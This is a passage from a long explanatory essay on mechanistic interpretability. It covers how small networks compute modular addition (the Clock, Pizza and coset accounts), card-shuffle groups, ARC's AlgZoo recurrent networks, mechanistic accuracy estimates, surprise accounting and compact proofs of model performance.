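| John loves Mary | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Mary loves John | −0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 |

All four numbers change when the two people swap roles, and no single number stands for John, Mary or the lover. But 0.8 times the top row plus 0.6 times the bottom row always gives the lover's vector. For "John loves Mary", the sum is (0.64 + 0.36, −0.48 + 0.48) = (1, 0), which is John's vector.

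Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that John and Mary are not really present in such a grid. They argued that the two are only components into which a mathematician can divide it, so they can't cause anything. The objection has some force, because one can divide the same four numbers in endless ways. It loses that force if later parts of the network take exactly these weighted sums and use the results, which experiments can test.

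In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more broadly for the "Explanatory View Hypothesis", that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. The most obvious support is that networks often do well on inputs that were not in their training data. A network can't have memorised the answers to those, so it must be using some regularity. But that regularity might take thousands of interacting parts to state, like the folding of Marr's protein. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge a similar gap. They add a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true.

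### Would a complete list of features be enough?

Interpretability researchers have the same disagreement over the strong claim that networks store all their features as directions in activation space. Many researchers have also assumed, often without saying so, that a person can recognise what each direction means by looking at it in isolation. If both were true, a long enough list of features would describe everything a network does, and people could check the network for safety by going through the list. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many candidate features, made this look possible when they began to produce millions of recognisable ones.

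A simple feature could be a direction in activation space without matching anything in the input or output. For example, a program that repeats an operation ten times uses a counter to determine when to stop, and a network might do something similar. Somebody who looked at the texts that activate the counter would probably see no pattern, because its meaning depends on the procedure it belongs to. They would then catalogue it as an uninterpretable feature, although it is simple.

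Search is a greater problem for the strong claim. In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last one wins. A program can play perfectly by trying every continuation. It treats an empty pile as lost for the player to move, and any other pile as won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position. It takes 1 counter from a pile of 7 and 2 from a pile of 5. An observer will soon notice that it leaves a multiple of three whenever it can.

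That is a simple and accurate description of the behaviour, but the program never divides by three or counts in threes. If it doesn't save its results, it visits positions 28,656 times when starting from 20 counters, with many repeats. It does compute a value, "lost", that is true for exactly the multiples of three, so a probe for "multiple of three" would work perfectly. That label would still be misleading, because the three comes from the rules of the game, just as the location of Cummins's house comes from the streets. If the rules also let players take three counters, changing only the search's list of legal moves would make it leave multiples of four.

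Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, gets much of its strength from search. Its network evaluates positions and may well represent some of what it has learned about them explicitly. But when a long search favours a move because it finds better continuations after it, the program may store only a number for that preference, without representing the reasons. Most language models are not designed to search this way, and whether training creates anything similar in their weights is an empirical question. The answer matters for safety because a system could consistently pursue a goal without having a "goal" feature to find, much as bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce, presumably without representing that aim.

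One could defend the strong claim by saying that the missing features exist but don't correspond to human concepts. This is hard to refute unless its defenders say what a feature is. If they define it as a single direction with a definite job, then a structure that clearly does a job but needs more than one direction counts against the claim. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) show in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Defenders could widen the definition to include circles, but each widening makes the claim easier to defend and less informative.

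Some functions with very short descriptions are hard for networks to learn, such as whether a long string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. But the difficulty of a task does not determine whether a network solves it explicitly or tacitly, because that depends on the method the network uses. For example, the searching program and one that divides by three play the same counter game by different methods.

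Fewer researchers now expect sparse autoencoders to recover a network's true list of variables, and many use them as a tool for exploration. Dennett's regress gives a reason to think the original hope was mistaken from the start. If someone says a network recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature, they still have to explain what activates that feature, which could be the letters alone or the grammar as well, and what the rest of the network does with it.

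## What do networks trained on modular addition compute inside?

Modular addition is the best-studied simple task that networks seem to solve with a simple internal mechanism. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each from 0 to n − 1, and has to output (a + b) mod n, the remainder after dividing their sum by n. Clocks add hours this way with n = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With n = 59, the answer for 40 and 30 is 11, because 70 − 59 = 11.

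As in the larger-number task, the network receives each number as a list of zeros with a single 1, so the input doesn't indicate that 12 comes after 11. The network computes a score for every possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is its output. Small networks can learn the whole addition table from part of it, often long after they have memorised their training examples. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

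### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. They concluded that it turns addition into rotation. Later researchers named this method the Clock.

The network begins by placing each number on a circle. During training it learns a vector for every possible input, called an embedding, and the embedding of a contains the coordinates

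(cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n)).

The whole number f is the frequency. With n = 59 and f = 1, the numbers go once round the circle in order, about 6.1 degrees apart. With f = 3, each step is three times as long, so the numbers go round three times.

The next step is to add the angles of a and b. The network has coordinates and not angles, but two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

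cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

A full turn changes neither the sine nor the cosine, so the network needs no separate step for subtracting n.

It then compares the result with every candidate answer c. The score for c is cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. Once the coordinates of a + b are available, this score is just a weighted sum of them. The network does all this for a few frequencies at once and adds up the results:

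score(c) = Σ cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), summed over the frequencies f.

For 40 and 30 with n = 59 and f = 1, the angles are 244.07 and 183.05 degrees. They add up to 427.12 degrees, which is a full turn plus 67.12 degrees, the angle for 11. So 11 gets a score of 1. But 10 and 12 are one step away, and each gets cos(2π/59), or about 0.994. The correct answer scores only about 0.006 higher, and a tiny error elsewhere in the network could erase that difference.

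Choosing a different frequency doesn't help. Because 59 is prime, every frequency puts the numbers on the same 59 points in a different order, so the right answer always has two neighbours 6.1 degrees away. What helps is combining frequencies, because each one gives the right answer different neighbours. Here are some scores for the frequencies 3, 17 and 44:

| Candidate answer | f = 3 | f = 17 | f = 44 | Total |
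|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 12 | 0.949 | −0.237 | −0.027 | 0.685 |
| 31 | 0.994 | 0.080 | 0.862 | 1.936 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 31, so the lead is now about 1.06, nearly 190 times what it was with one frequency.

### The evidence for the Clock

Nanda and colleagues applied Fourier analysis to the network's weights and activations to look for this structure. With n = 113 there are 56 frequencies, and a random set of embeddings would contain some of each. Only six were noticeably present in the trained embeddings, and the rest of the network used five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights from the middle units to the 113 scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. A sum of five cosines, as in the formula above, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores.

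They also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except those frequencies cut it by 70 per cent, so what the formula left out was mostly noise. In another test, they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 middle units with values from a short trigonometric formula, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent.

These tests are strong evidence that the network uses a few circles and that its scores are sums of cosines. They show much less about how the network computes the scores from the circles. The identities require multiplying cos x by cos y, and a ReLU doesn't multiply its inputs. The short formula describes what the middle units output for each pair of numbers, but not how they compute it.

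### Finding the midpoint

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether every network learns the same method. They trained two one-layer transformers with n = 59. Transformers normally use attention, which mixes information from different parts of the input in proportions that depend on the input. This multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another, so attention could compute the products that the Clock needs. One network had ordinary attention. In the other, Zhong and colleagues fixed the proportions, so attention could only add the two embeddings together.

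The network with fixed attention still learned the task, and Zhong and colleagues called its method the Pizza. The method takes the midpoint of the straight line joining a and b on the circle. For 40 and 30 at f = 1, this midpoint lies at 213.56 degrees, 0.86 from the centre. For 5 and 6, whose answer is also 11, it lies in the opposite direction, at 33.56 degrees. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the 59 possible lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza.

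To find the answer, the network has to identify the line whichever side the midpoint is on. Doubling the midpoint's angle does this, because 33.56 and 213.56 degrees both double to 67.12 degrees, the position of 11, after removing full turns. ReLUs can do the doubling approximately. Two of them make an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and |cos t| − |sin t| approximates cos 2t.

The score is then

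|cos(πf(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. When the midpoint is close to the centre, every candidate gets a score close to zero. This happens at f = 1 for 50 and 20, which also give 11 but are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is only 0.027 from the centre. Other frequencies have to make up for this, such as f = 17, where the same pair's midpoint is 0.44 from the centre.

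This weakness helps to tell the methods apart. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, it got 32.8 per cent of the answers right and failed completely at certain differences between a and b. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its remaining scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on that difference in this way.

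Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks, varying how much the attention was fixed. They found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as attention became freer, and in wider networks the switch came at a freer setting. All the networks they compared answered every test question correctly, so their answers alone would not have shown which method they used.

Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed their test for circular embeddings. Some of the others had numbers arranged along a line or a looping curve, which they left for later study. The test required the four largest components of the embeddings to be almost perfect waves, so a network that failed it might still have used circles. Even so, networks with such a readable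 method are less common than the best-known examples suggest.

### How the middle layer doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by trying every input, which doesn't explain how hundreds of units together produce it. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found the missing pattern in networks with fixed attention. Nearly every unit responds mainly to a single frequency and has its own phase φ, which shifts its wave left or right. If a unit's incoming weights have phase φ, its outgoing weights have a phase of almost exactly 2φ.

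A ReLU cuts off the bottom half of a wave, and the clipped wave contains a ripple at twice the original frequency. If many units have evenly spread phases, adding up their outputs with these weights cancels nearly everything except that ripple. With infinitely many units, the sum would become an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(πf(a + b)/n + φ)) · cos(2πfc/n + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), for φ from −π to π.

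The right-hand side is the Clock's score, apart from the constant. Each real unit acts as one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the estimate was within 3 to 5 per cent of the true area.

This explanation also made it possible to put an upper limit on the error without running the network on every pair of numbers. The guaranteed limits were loose, between 48 and 70 per cent, but obtaining them with so little computation required knowing about the integral. The pattern was common but not universal. Of 151 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and choice of training examples, 100 had matching incoming and outgoing frequencies in all relevant units. In 78 of those 100, the phases clearly doubled at every main frequency, and in 54 they were roughly evenly spread.

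Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in their network's scores and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent, although the network could not run the Clock's attention step. This is because most units also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. The wave adds to the right answer's score exactly when the midpoint is close to the centre, so it largely corrects the Pizza's weakness. Zhong and colleagues had seen extra circles of this kind but thought they hardly affected the final predictions. Both findings can be right, because a correction can change the scores a lot without changing which answer scores highest.

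### One method or several?

The universality hypothesis holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If it is true, researchers can study a few networks and apply what they learn to others. *The Clock and the Pizza* reported what looked like a counterexample, in which a small change in network design seemed to produce a different algorithm for the same task.

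*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the two are versions of one method, which it compares to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. This theorem lets us split a calculation into smaller ones. For example, we can work out (60 + 41) mod 91 using remainders mod 7 and mod 13, because 91 = 7 × 13. Dividing 60 and 41 by 7 leaves 4 and 6, which add up to 3 mod 7. Dividing them by 13 leaves 8 and 2, which add up to 10 mod 13. The answer is 10, the only number from 0 to 90 that fits both results.

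The number 59 has no such factors, but a network can do something similar with groups of near neighbours. On the circle with frequency 3, the closest numbers to 11 are 31 and 50. With frequency 17 they are 4 and 18, and with frequency 44 they are 7 and 15. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different neighbourhood, and only 11 is at the centre of all three. McCracken and colleagues call such a neighbourhood an approximate coset, after "coset", the term for a group of numbers that share a remainder.

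They tested this on transformers and on plain networks without attention, with one to four layers and many training settings. In the first layer, the sum that a typical unit passes to its ReLU was very close to

cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂),

which is one wave for a plus one for b, with no multiplication. Nanda and colleagues had described the units with products of waves, but they fitted the activations after the ReLU, and the ReLU can produce such products from a plain sum. Under a wide range of settings, McCracken and colleagues could replace the units with fitted waves and keep 100 per cent accuracy. Networks trained with n = 66 also preferred frequencies that share a factor with 66, as one would expect if they were using something like the theorem.

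The number of frequencies a network needs grows very slowly as n increases. McCracken and colleagues prove that four random frequencies at n = 59 give at least an even chance that the right answer leads every other answer by more than 0.4. At n = 5,900, eight give at least an even chance of a lead of more than 0.8. The trained networks followed this logarithmic pattern, except those with one hidden layer that receive the switches directly, without learned embeddings. These use about n/2 frequencies, which is 29 for n = 59. Adding either embeddings or another layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. The same behaviour can therefore come from very different numbers of parts, as with the look-up table.

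The unified description, "pick a few frequencies and combine their neighbourhoods", covers both the Clock and the Pizza because it leaves out how a network combines a with b, which is where they differ. It is a useful general description, and it predicts how many frequencies to expect. But predicting which questions a damaged network would get wrong still requires the details it leaves out.

### A disc or a doughnut

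Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went back to those details and reached a more surprising conclusion. They grouped all the first-layer units with the same frequency and looked at the shape that their inputs trace out over every pair of numbers. If a typical unit treats a and b alike, its two phases are equal, and the sum it passes to its ReLU becomes

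cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ) = (cos x + cos y) cos φ − (sin x + sin y) sin φ,

where x and y are the angles of a and b. The phase differs from unit to unit, but every unit receives a mixture of the same two quantities, cos x + cos y and sin x + sin y. These are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, multiplied by two. Hundreds of units therefore carry only two dimensions of information, and the possible values fill a disc.

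If the two phases are independent, the units need the four quantities cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y. The shape is then a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with separate directions around it for a and b. The disc has rank 2 and the torus has rank 4. Adding the coordinates of a and b in pairs flattens the torus into the disc.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. Both networks had disc-shaped representations, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation in each. Hundreds of newly trained transformers also tended to form discs, whether attention was fixed or free. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, typically formed a torus. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur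 naturally in practice".

This is convincing for the published example, but the general conclusion goes too far. They rule out a Clock in which attention finishes adding the angles before the first ReLU. That is Zhong and colleagues' more specific version of the idea, whereas Nanda and colleagues had said that attention and the ReLU layer share the computation. The appendices to *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* also report that some units in networks with ordinary attention receive a product term, and that the two kinds of transformer still differ measurably. Attention seems to do a little of the multiplication and the ReLUs most of it.

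Newer results fit this reading. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies one of the tests from Zhong and colleagues to networks trained with several learning rules at n = 31. The test measures how little a network's score for the right answer depends on the difference between a and b. The original Clock network got 0.85 and the Pizza network 0.17, while all the new networks got between 0.976 and 0.990. The new networks resemble the Clock on this test, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with a torus also get high values, so a high value doesn't show that a network adds angles the way the Clock was supposed to.

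### Combining shuffles

A similar dispute arose over a harder task. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing two shuffles in a row is equivalent to doing a single one of the 120. A network can learn to predict that single shuffle from the other two. Mathematicians call a set of operations like this a group, and addition mod n is a simpler example. Order matters when combining shuffles, unlike when adding numbers.

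Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve all such tasks in the same way. The network assigns each shuffle a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. It multiplies the matrices for a and b, multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c, and scores c by the sum of the final product's diagonal. If c is right, the final product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the diagonal sum is 2 cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), so the Clock is a special case.

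The evidence was similar to that for the Clock. Two families of matrices explained about 85 per cent of the variation in the 120 scores, and removing the more important one raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But across 50 training runs, networks learned different families and different numbers of them, and did not always learn the simplest ones. Chughtai and colleagues took this as support for a weak form of universality, in which networks share a general method but not the particular features.

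Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same design and came to a different conclusion. In their account, the units mostly answer small questions, such as whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some place, say p. The second shuffle fills place 1 with whatever card it finds in some place q. The answer is yes exactly when p and q are the same. A unit can check this by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and computing

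ReLU(value of q − value of p).

This is zero when p equals q, but also when the difference is negative, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed. Both units output zero only when p equals q, which means the answer is yes. Twenty-five such questions, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, are enough to identify any shuffle without any unit having to multiply matrices.

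The two groups could disagree about the same kind of network because the algorithms they proposed leave similar traces. Any quantity that depends only on where one card goes is a weighted sum of entries from the more important family of matrices, plus a constant. A network that tracked cards would therefore appear to contain those matrices under the analysis Chughtai and colleagues used, and removing them would ruin its performance. Chughtai and colleagues' interventions showed which information the network needs, but could not show that it multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues tested their own account with interventions on its specific predictions, but they warned that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation, even in a setting this simple.

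Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, have since described another circuit and backed it with formal proofs. McCracken and colleagues favour Stander and colleagues' account because its groups of shuffles are exact versions of the approximate neighbourhoods in their own account. They conjecture that networks will use such neighbourhoods for every group, but they tested only modular addition themselves.

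### What the revisions left in place

Later work on modular addition has not overturned the circles, the small number of frequencies in networks with learned embeddings, or the cosine-shaped scores. Barez and colleagues still describe the recovered algorithm as trigonometric identities, which is a fair description of what the network achieves. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same ingredients in a model that takes images of two numbers and generates an image of the answer. Its attention layer holds separate sines and cosines for a and b, and the next layer holds their products. The frequencies a network ends up with are largely accidental, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces them to the random starting weights of each unit.

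Researchers kept revising their account of the middle step, where the network combines the two numbers, partly because they judged accounts by how much variation a formula explained, and rival formulas explain much of the same variation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* tested this directly, using artificial scores instead of a network's. The waves from the Clock account explained 81 per cent of the variation in pure Pizza scores, and those from the Pizza account explained 81 per cent in pure Clock scores. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for either method unless researchers also test the other. Removing a frequency doesn't distinguish the methods either, since it would damage both kinds of network. Experiments were more informative when the accounts predicted different results, such as keeping a single circle and checking whether the errors depended on a − b.

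The choice of notation also affected what researchers found. Earlier work reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, with no simple pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, shows that a simple pattern appears when the numbers are listed in a different order. With n = 7, the powers of 3 give the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before repeating. Multiplying two numbers means adding their positions in this list, counting from zero. For example, 2 and 4 are at positions 2 and 4, which add up to 6. That is a full cycle, back to position 0, so the answer is 1. This matches 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1. In this order, the network's weights show a few clean waves, as they do for addition.

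## Can a tiny network that does an easy task be fully explained?

Researchers who study modular addition agree that most of the networks use circles, but they have repeatedly revised their accounts of how those networks combine the two numbers. A complete explanation would settle every such step. *AlgZoo* shows how hard it is to explain even very small networks completely. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published this collection of trained networks in January 2026. Each network has between 8 and 1,408 weights and does a simple task, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC more or less fully understands one with 32 weights, but could not fully explain one with 432 weights despite a lot of work.

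### A network with ten weights

The networks that ARC studied longest output the position of the second-largest number. They are recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and update the same few units after each number. If hₜ is the vector of activations after t numbers, the network computes

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Whₜ + uxₜ)

scores = Vhₙ

where xₜ is the next number, n is the length of the list, and u, W and V hold the weights. Every position gets a score, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer.

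For lists of two numbers, two units are enough. The network then has ten weights, with two in u, four in W and four in V. ARC built a perfect version by hand using only the weights 1 and −1. If the two units have the values p and q, then reading a number x changes them to

new p = ReLU(q − p + x) and new q = ReLU(p − q − x).

At the end, position 0 scores p − q and position 1 scores q − p.

For the list (3, 1), the units are (3, 0) after the network reads 3. After it reads 1, p is ReLU(0 − 3 + 1) = 0 and q is ReLU(3 − 0 − 1) = 2, so the units are (0, 2). The scores are (−2, 2), and the answer is position 1, where the smaller number is.

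This works for every pair because, after one step, p − q always equals the first number. If that number is positive, p holds it, and if it is negative, q holds its size. The next step subtracts one number from the other, and the scores show which is larger.

The trained network is similar but less tidy. After harmless rescaling, its weights have the same signs as the hand-built ones, but those in W are not exactly 1 and −1. Suppose, for example, that the update were

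new p = ReLU(1.1q − 0.9p + x) and new q = ReLU(1.1p − 0.9q − x).

For the list (3, 2.9), the units end at 0.2 and 0.4, and the network correctly picks position 1. Both units are active at the end, whereas only one would be in the hand-built network, and their inaccuracies cancel. If we change 0.9 to 1, they no longer cancel. For the list (3, 3.1), the units then end at 0.1 and 0.2, so the network wrongly picks position 1.

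ARC worked out how well the inaccuracies cancel in the real network. If each list (x₀, x₁) is a point on a plane, the network divides the plane into six wedges, and in each one the difference between the scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. In four wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, so their coefficients have to match, and they do to within about 1 part in 2,048.

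The line where the network changes its answer is therefore tilted very slightly away from the correct one. The test numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, so the points are spread evenly in all directions. The error rate is the share of directions that fall between the two lines, about 1 in 13,000 (1 in 2π × 2,048). This is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

### Estimating accuracy without samples

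ARC calls a figure like this a mechanistic estimate because it comes from reasoning about the weights rather than from running the network on examples. For ARC, explaining a trained network means producing such an estimate of how well it performs. These estimates can be bad. If a network chooses among ten positions, "10 per cent accurate" counts as a mechanistic estimate, and anyone can make it without looking at the weights.

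The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) says that "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but illustrates it with a program that outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the program nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred cases but assume nothing about the other inputs without a structural reason. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) extends this rule to every part of a network. If two units rise and fall together on a hundred examples, that alone does not justify assuming that they do so in general.

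This restriction exists because some failures may be too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The disaster then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and finding one case by random testing would take around 10¹⁸ tries. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

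### Competing with sampling

One way to judge a mechanistic estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat because it works well however the network computes its answers. If a network is right 95.3 per cent of the time, 10,000 random lists give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. But for the ten-weight network, ARC's handful of calculations was as precise as tens of thousands of samples.

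ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method, given a suitable explanation of a network, can always estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling in about the same time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. Sampling with 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the network's outputs. The explanation can be no longer than roughly the list of weights. To prevent it from simply stating the answer, ARC requires the method to be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

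The conjecture remains open. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports that a stronger version failed. The squared error of sampling shrinks like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on as samples accumulate, and the sum of those terms grows without limit. ARC had hoped that some mechanistic method would always keep this sum finite. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC checked in Lean, a proof-checking language. The counterexample removes a promising way to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with a formal test, but it does not refute the original principle.

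### Counting surprises

ARC's other way to judge an explanation is surprise accounting, which measures how much the explanation leaves to chance. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin toss carries 1 bit and a 1-in-2,048 coincidence carries 11. The total is

surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once one has the explanation.

Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* demonstrates surprise accounting on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs, which allow 256 combinations, and it outputs "true" for all of them. If "true" and "false" were equally likely for each output, that would be 256 bits of surprise. An explanation might then use the fact that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying that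 the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit, and the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, for a total of about 107.

The bottom half of the circuit exactly negates the top half. A small version would be "(A and B) or (not A or not B)", which is true whatever A and B are. Checking that every gate in the larger circuit follows this pattern brings the total to 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

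The circuit's behaviour has a very short description, "always output true", but that doesn't explain why this arrangement of gates behaves that way. Surprise accounting also allows a look-up table as an explanation if there is no better one, for example when a network has memorised unrelated facts.

For the trained ten-weight network, the count is as follows:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
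| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients match to 1 part in 2,048 in the other two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no more than the bits of selection that training applied to the weights. It thinks a total of 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to make the coefficients match.

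That judgement is reasonable but not a measurement, because ARC gives no separate figure for how much selection took place. The count also depends on which alternatives are considered. The OR gate counts as 1 bit if the only alternative was an AND gate, but as more if the designer could have chosen from ten kinds of gate. Description length has a similar problem, because it depends on the choice of language.

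### From 32 weights to 432

Checking every region is practical for a network this small, but the number of regions can grow exponentially as a recurrent network reads more numbers. The 32-weight network has four units, reads three numbers and is 98.5 per cent accurate. Even for this network, ARC had to shorten the work by using approximate symmetries between its parts. The resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure than for the smaller one. ARC also used what it learned to build a better version by hand, which is 99.99 per cent accurate.

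The network with 432 weights has 16 units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Here ARC looked for units with recognisable jobs. Units 2 and 4 hardly depend on any of the others, and their weights are close to whole numbers. If we round those weights, then reading a number x gives

new unit 2 = unit 2 + unit 4

new unit 4 = ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4).

Together, the two units track the largest number so far. Unit 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and unit 4 holds how much the latest number exceeds it. If every number is negative, both stay at zero.

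Three more units build on this pair. Unit 7 computes how far the latest number falls short of the maximum. Units 6 and 1 do the same, but each leaves out one earlier number when it takes the maximum. Unit 6 leaves out the number just before the latest one, and unit 1 leaves out the one before that. With rounded weights, their values for a list that starts 2, 7, 5, 3 are:

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 | Unit 6 | Unit 1 |
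|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In the last row, unit 7 has the value 4 because 3 is 4 below the maximum of 7. Unit 6 leaves out the 5, which makes no difference. Unit 1 leaves out the 7, so the maximum drops to 5 and the unit's value is 2. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for the task because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then equals the second-largest.

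ARC then built a 22-unit network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima. It is right 99 per cent of the time. This shows that the idea works, but it doesn't explain the trained network, which has only 16 units and so can't contain a copy of the larger design. ARC also could not match most of the trained units with units in its own network. The two networks behave differently on at least 3.7 per cent of lists, because the trained one is wrong on 4.7 per cent and the hand-built one on 1 per cent.

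Most of the remaining 11 units have many strong connections, so ARC could not isolate them in the same way. It also had no good way to handle rounding. Treating a weight of 0.97 as 1, for example, causes little error in one unit, but the errors matter more in units that depend on several others. ARC therefore had a partial description of the network but no adequate estimate of its accuracy.

### What other people found

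ARC challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, with no more error than sampling would give for the same amount of computation. Because someone could match a single figure by luck or by copying the known accuracy of 95.3 per cent, ARC suggested testing a method on many copies of the network with random noise added to their weights.

Two people posted partial analyses in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that the input that units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the rest of the network is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, but the commenter had not examined most of the other units and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

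The other commenter, Martin Keane, found that removing almost any unit sharply reduced accuracy, so the 11 unexplained units matter too. In his description, the activations follow a spiral as the network reads more numbers, and the angle they reach indicates a position in the list. A smaller adjustment then depends on whether the largest or the second-largest number came first. He also found that the network was always right when he set all the numbers except the two largest to zero.

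These are real discoveries, but they rest partly on patterns in the activations for sample lists, and ARC's rules don't allow that kind of evidence. Someone replying to Keane asked him to deduce those patterns from the weights and turn his account into an estimate of accuracy. He then worked out which units are active at each step. This determines whether each ReLU passes its input through or outputs zero, so each step becomes a weighted sum and the steps can be combined into one. He was unsure whether this was what had been asked for.

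In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk from 31 August, Hilton (2026) still described matching sampling on such networks as "surprisingly difficult". No solution seems to have appeared by early December. ARC's difficulty also extends beyond this network, as it acknowledged in June that it had no non-trivial example in which it fully understood how to describe a network's structure and use that description in an estimate. It called good toy examples "a huge win" and said that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

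### Proofs about a network that picks the maximum

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer to output the largest of several whole numbers. Instead of estimating its accuracy, they proved lower limits on it in several ways.

The most precise proof runs the network on every possible input and counts the correct answers. This proof quickly becomes very long, since there are already 16,777,216 lists of four numbers between 1 and 64. A one-line proof is also possible, but it shows only that the network is at least 0 per cent accurate. Gross and his co-authors found proofs between these extremes that use knowledge of the network's structure. The more structure a proof uses, the shorter it can be for the same guarantee, so proof length is a measure of how well someone understands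 the network.

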